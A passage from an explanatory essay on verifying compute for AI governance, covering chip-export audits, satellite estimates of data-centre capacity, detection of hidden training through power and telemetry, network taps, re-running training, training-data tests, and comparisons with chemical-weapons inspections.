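Counting the chips would settle some cases. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia did the audit in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. After visiting more warehouses, it said it had identified "substantially" all of them, but did not say how many it had found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited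 denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia was auditing its own customer, so it had a reason to hope for a clean result, as did the auditors in Gujarat who were hired by the plants they audited.

A buyer's electricity supply can also show that an order is implausible. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Grunewald notes that all of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. UN inspectors used the same reasoning when they compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with what its hospitals could use. Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, reports that US officials have pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers.

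Export licences should soon provide more records. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments monthly, so some of the new records will be self-reported.

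### Estimating a data centre's capacity from above

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre indicates how much computing goes on inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how researchers identify the type of equipment in satellite images, count the units and measure the fans. They then calculate:

Computing power supply = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

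Number of chips = computing power supply ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

The "computing power supply" is the electricity available to the computers, and the overheads allow for lighting, networking and other equipment. If a building can supply 100 megawatts to its computers, each chip uses 1,000 watts, and other computing equipment adds 74 per cent to that, the building can power about 57,000 chips.

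At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. The predictions came to between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, but the researchers had tuned the model on those same figures. A separate analysis suggests that 80 per cent of the estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The researchers once mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's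 standard data centres because they have no obvious external fans.

The number and type of chips are harder to establish than the power supply. Unless the owner has disclosed the chips, researchers infer them from estimates of who bought which model, so the result depends partly on the sales data they might otherwise use it to check. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

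Incomplete coverage is a larger problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI compute (range 30 to 78 per cent). Researchers find most sites through news, company announcements and permits, which are less available in some countries. US Federal Reserve staff treat the Chinese data they take from Epoch as a lower bound (Federal Reserve, 2026).

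### Why capacity doesn't show what ran

Suppose a satellite estimate correctly puts 100,000 chips in a data centre, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total depends on how much of that peak speed the operator uses:

| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 13% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

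If the estimated number of chips could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the figure for 40 per cent becomes a range from 2.2 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough to show that the site could have trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not that it did. The chips could instead have been used during the three months to train 31 models, each just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or to answer customers' questions.

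Outsiders often don't know who uses a data centre. In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents, but lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, only as a "speculative" user.

The Montreal Protocol has the same difficulty with feedstock, because a country can report the correct total but misstate its use. The new American rule on rented chips creates a similar opportunity for false reporting, since it exempts compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that a user sees. A customer could claim this exemption and train a language model instead, and the data center would look much the same in satellite images.

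### Checking what the chips did

To check the label, an inspector needs evidence from inside the data centre. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. These two tasks correspond closely to checking correctness and completeness. They propose six largely separate layers of checks. Three rely on security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

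The layers that rely on people could start soonest because they need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

**Power use.** During training, a chip's power use rises and falls as the model processes a batch of data, adjusts its parameters and starts again. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second samples from one Nvidia H200 chip as it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. They also tried four ways to disguise training as inference, the ordinary use of a finished model. For three of them,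 a detector that had not been trained on that disguise still identified at least 99 per cent of the disguised training.

This is an advance, because in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described resistance to deliberate evasion as undemonstrated. But one of the four disguises worked better than the others, and an operator needs only one that works. A small error rate also matters when an inspector takes many samples. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 samples come from hidden training, and the detector misclassifies 3 per cent of each kind of sample. It would flag 970 samples correctly and 2,970 wrongly, so about three quarters of the alarms would be false. Sampling the same chips repeatedly would help, as long as the errors were independent.

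Metering a whole building would be simpler for an inspector than metering each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a way to find the rhythm of training in a data centre's total power use, but tests it only on simulated data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements, including some of training hidden inside a declared customer-facing service, but they all come from a single H200 GPU.

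Chips already record data such as their temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a detector trained on more than 1,400 such records, covering 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised. Reading these records hardly slows the chip, whereas an earlier method with more detailed counters made programs take at least 13 times as long. However, the operator normally controls the software that passes the records on, and could tamper with them. A chip could sign its own records to prevent this, but inspectors would then have to trust whoever designed and made the chip.

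**Network taps.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each message it would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. The operator would keep the messages and the inspector would keep the hashes. Later, the inspector could pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching messages in a secure facility for a check against its declaration. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one with probability:

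1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks will find a false one 96 per cent of the time, but if only one in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. The device stops the results of secret training from being secretly removed, but it doesn't stop the training itself, and the inspector would have to watch the building for hidden cables and radios. So far the device is only a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

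In **partial re-running**, the developer saves a copy of the model's parameters at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings used. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that stretch of training and compares the result with the next saved copy. If a training run has 1,000 intervals and 5 per cent of them are false, the inspector must repeat 59 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. For the run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP above, repeating 59 intervals would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for a whole model.

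Researchers have shown that re-running training to check a developer's report works on small models, but also that developers can cheat. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this check in 2021, and within about a year Rui Zhang and colleagues had forged convincing training records with much less work than real training takes. Rounding differs slightly between chips, so the inspector has to accept small mismatches, and forged records can pass if their errors stay within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such a check as an unsolved problem.

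### Testing claims about training data

A developer that has kept full records could also prove what data it used. Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a method for this "proof of training data" in 2023. The inspector re-runs parts of the training and also tests saved copies of the model, because a model fits a text unusually well just after training on it. If a saved copy doesn't show this effect for the texts that the developer says it has just used, the declaration is probably false. In experiments on small models, these checks caught every attack known from earlier work on such proofs. A small amount of undeclared data is harder to detect, because the inspector doesn't have those texts to test and their effect may be no larger than the rounding differences allowed in a re-run.

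Without the developer's records, outsiders can only test the finished model. A membership test estimates whether a text was in the training data by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than expected for unseen text. Researchers score these tests by how often they rank a text from the training set above one from outside it, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. Weijia Shi and colleagues reported an average of 72 per cent in 2023. But they had compared older Wikipedia articles with ones about later events, and critics showed that a program could tell the two apart by dates and wording without using the model. When Michael Duan and colleagues drew both sets of texts from the same sources in 2024, most tests barely beat guessing. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues used a method that needed far more computation and still scored below 70 per cent in realistic conditions.

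At these error rates, a membership test on one document can't support an accusation. Three other kinds of evidence are stronger:

- **Long quotations.** A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that one version of Llama 3.1 had memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Such a result is hard to explain unless the text, or many long extracts, were in the training data. But they also found that even the largest models had not memorised most books, so a failure to quote a book doesn't show that the developer left it out.
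- **Whole collections.** Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined weak signals from many documents and identified the collections a model had trained on, with no false accusations in their experiments. The method needs similar texts that the developer certainly didn't use, which an author may not have.
- **Planted text.** A publisher can generate 1,000 random phrases, put one of them on its website and keep the others secret. If a model later finds the published phrase the most familiar of the 1,000, there is only one chance in 1,000 that this is a coincidence. The publisher has to do this before the developer collects the data.

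These tests all start with a text that someone suspects the developer used, so they can't produce a list of what is missing from a declaration.

Data is also much easier to move than chips. At about four bytes a token, the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1 would take up about 62 terabytes and fit on three large hard drives. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. This plan didn't require moving chips across a border, and a customs officer would have had little reason to look at the drives. Copying data also leaves the original in place, so an auditor can't detect a transfer by checking for missing stock, as they can with chemicals.

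### Is AI compute easier to verify than chemicals?

Far fewer companies make advanced AI chips than make controlled chemicals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much as Nvidia in 2026. By contrast, the OPCW's inspectors have 5,072 industrial facilities to cover. Chips also stay in place and can carry serial numbers, while a gas ends up in foam or the air.

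The largest data centres are hard to hide. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for their computers, an average of nearly 160 megawatts each. To keep a new site of this size secret, its owner would have to conceal the building, the power supply and the cooling equipment.

These advantages are greatest for the biggest projects and could shrink. Many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a large amount of compute. If more countries learn to make advanced chips, Nvidia's accounts will reveal less. Researchers have also concentrated on specialised AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, leaves consumer graphics chips to later work.

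The first big complication is that developers can rent chips on another continent, whereas a country that wants a banned chemical usually has to make or import it. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. In April, before rebuilding its model, it had put the share at more than a third, which suggests how uncertain such figures are.

Cloud companies could close part of this gap because they keep billing records, which they have a commercial reason to get right. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that they report each customer's total compute to the US government twice a year. It also proposes that the companies share information, because a customer could avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by buying 4 × 10²⁵ from each of three companies. Splitting one training run between distant sites is technically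 harder than training at one site. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model across three continents, but the training used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, a problem that chemical treaties hardly face, since a tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage in one year as in the next. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. A treaty could lower its threshold to keep up, but it would then have to cover more developers and smaller sites, which are the hardest to detect.

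Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle to AI inspections than to chemical ones, because an inspector who copies a model's parameters has the developer's main product, while a chemical inspector who takes a sample does not have the factory. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed is meant to avoid this by giving the inspector only hashes and keeping the full messages in a secure facility. Both sides would still have to agree on who builds and guards that facility. Chemical companies accepted inspections under rules that protect confidential information, so secrecy need not rule out an agreement on AI, but those companies weren't handing over anything that a rival could copy in full and use the same day.
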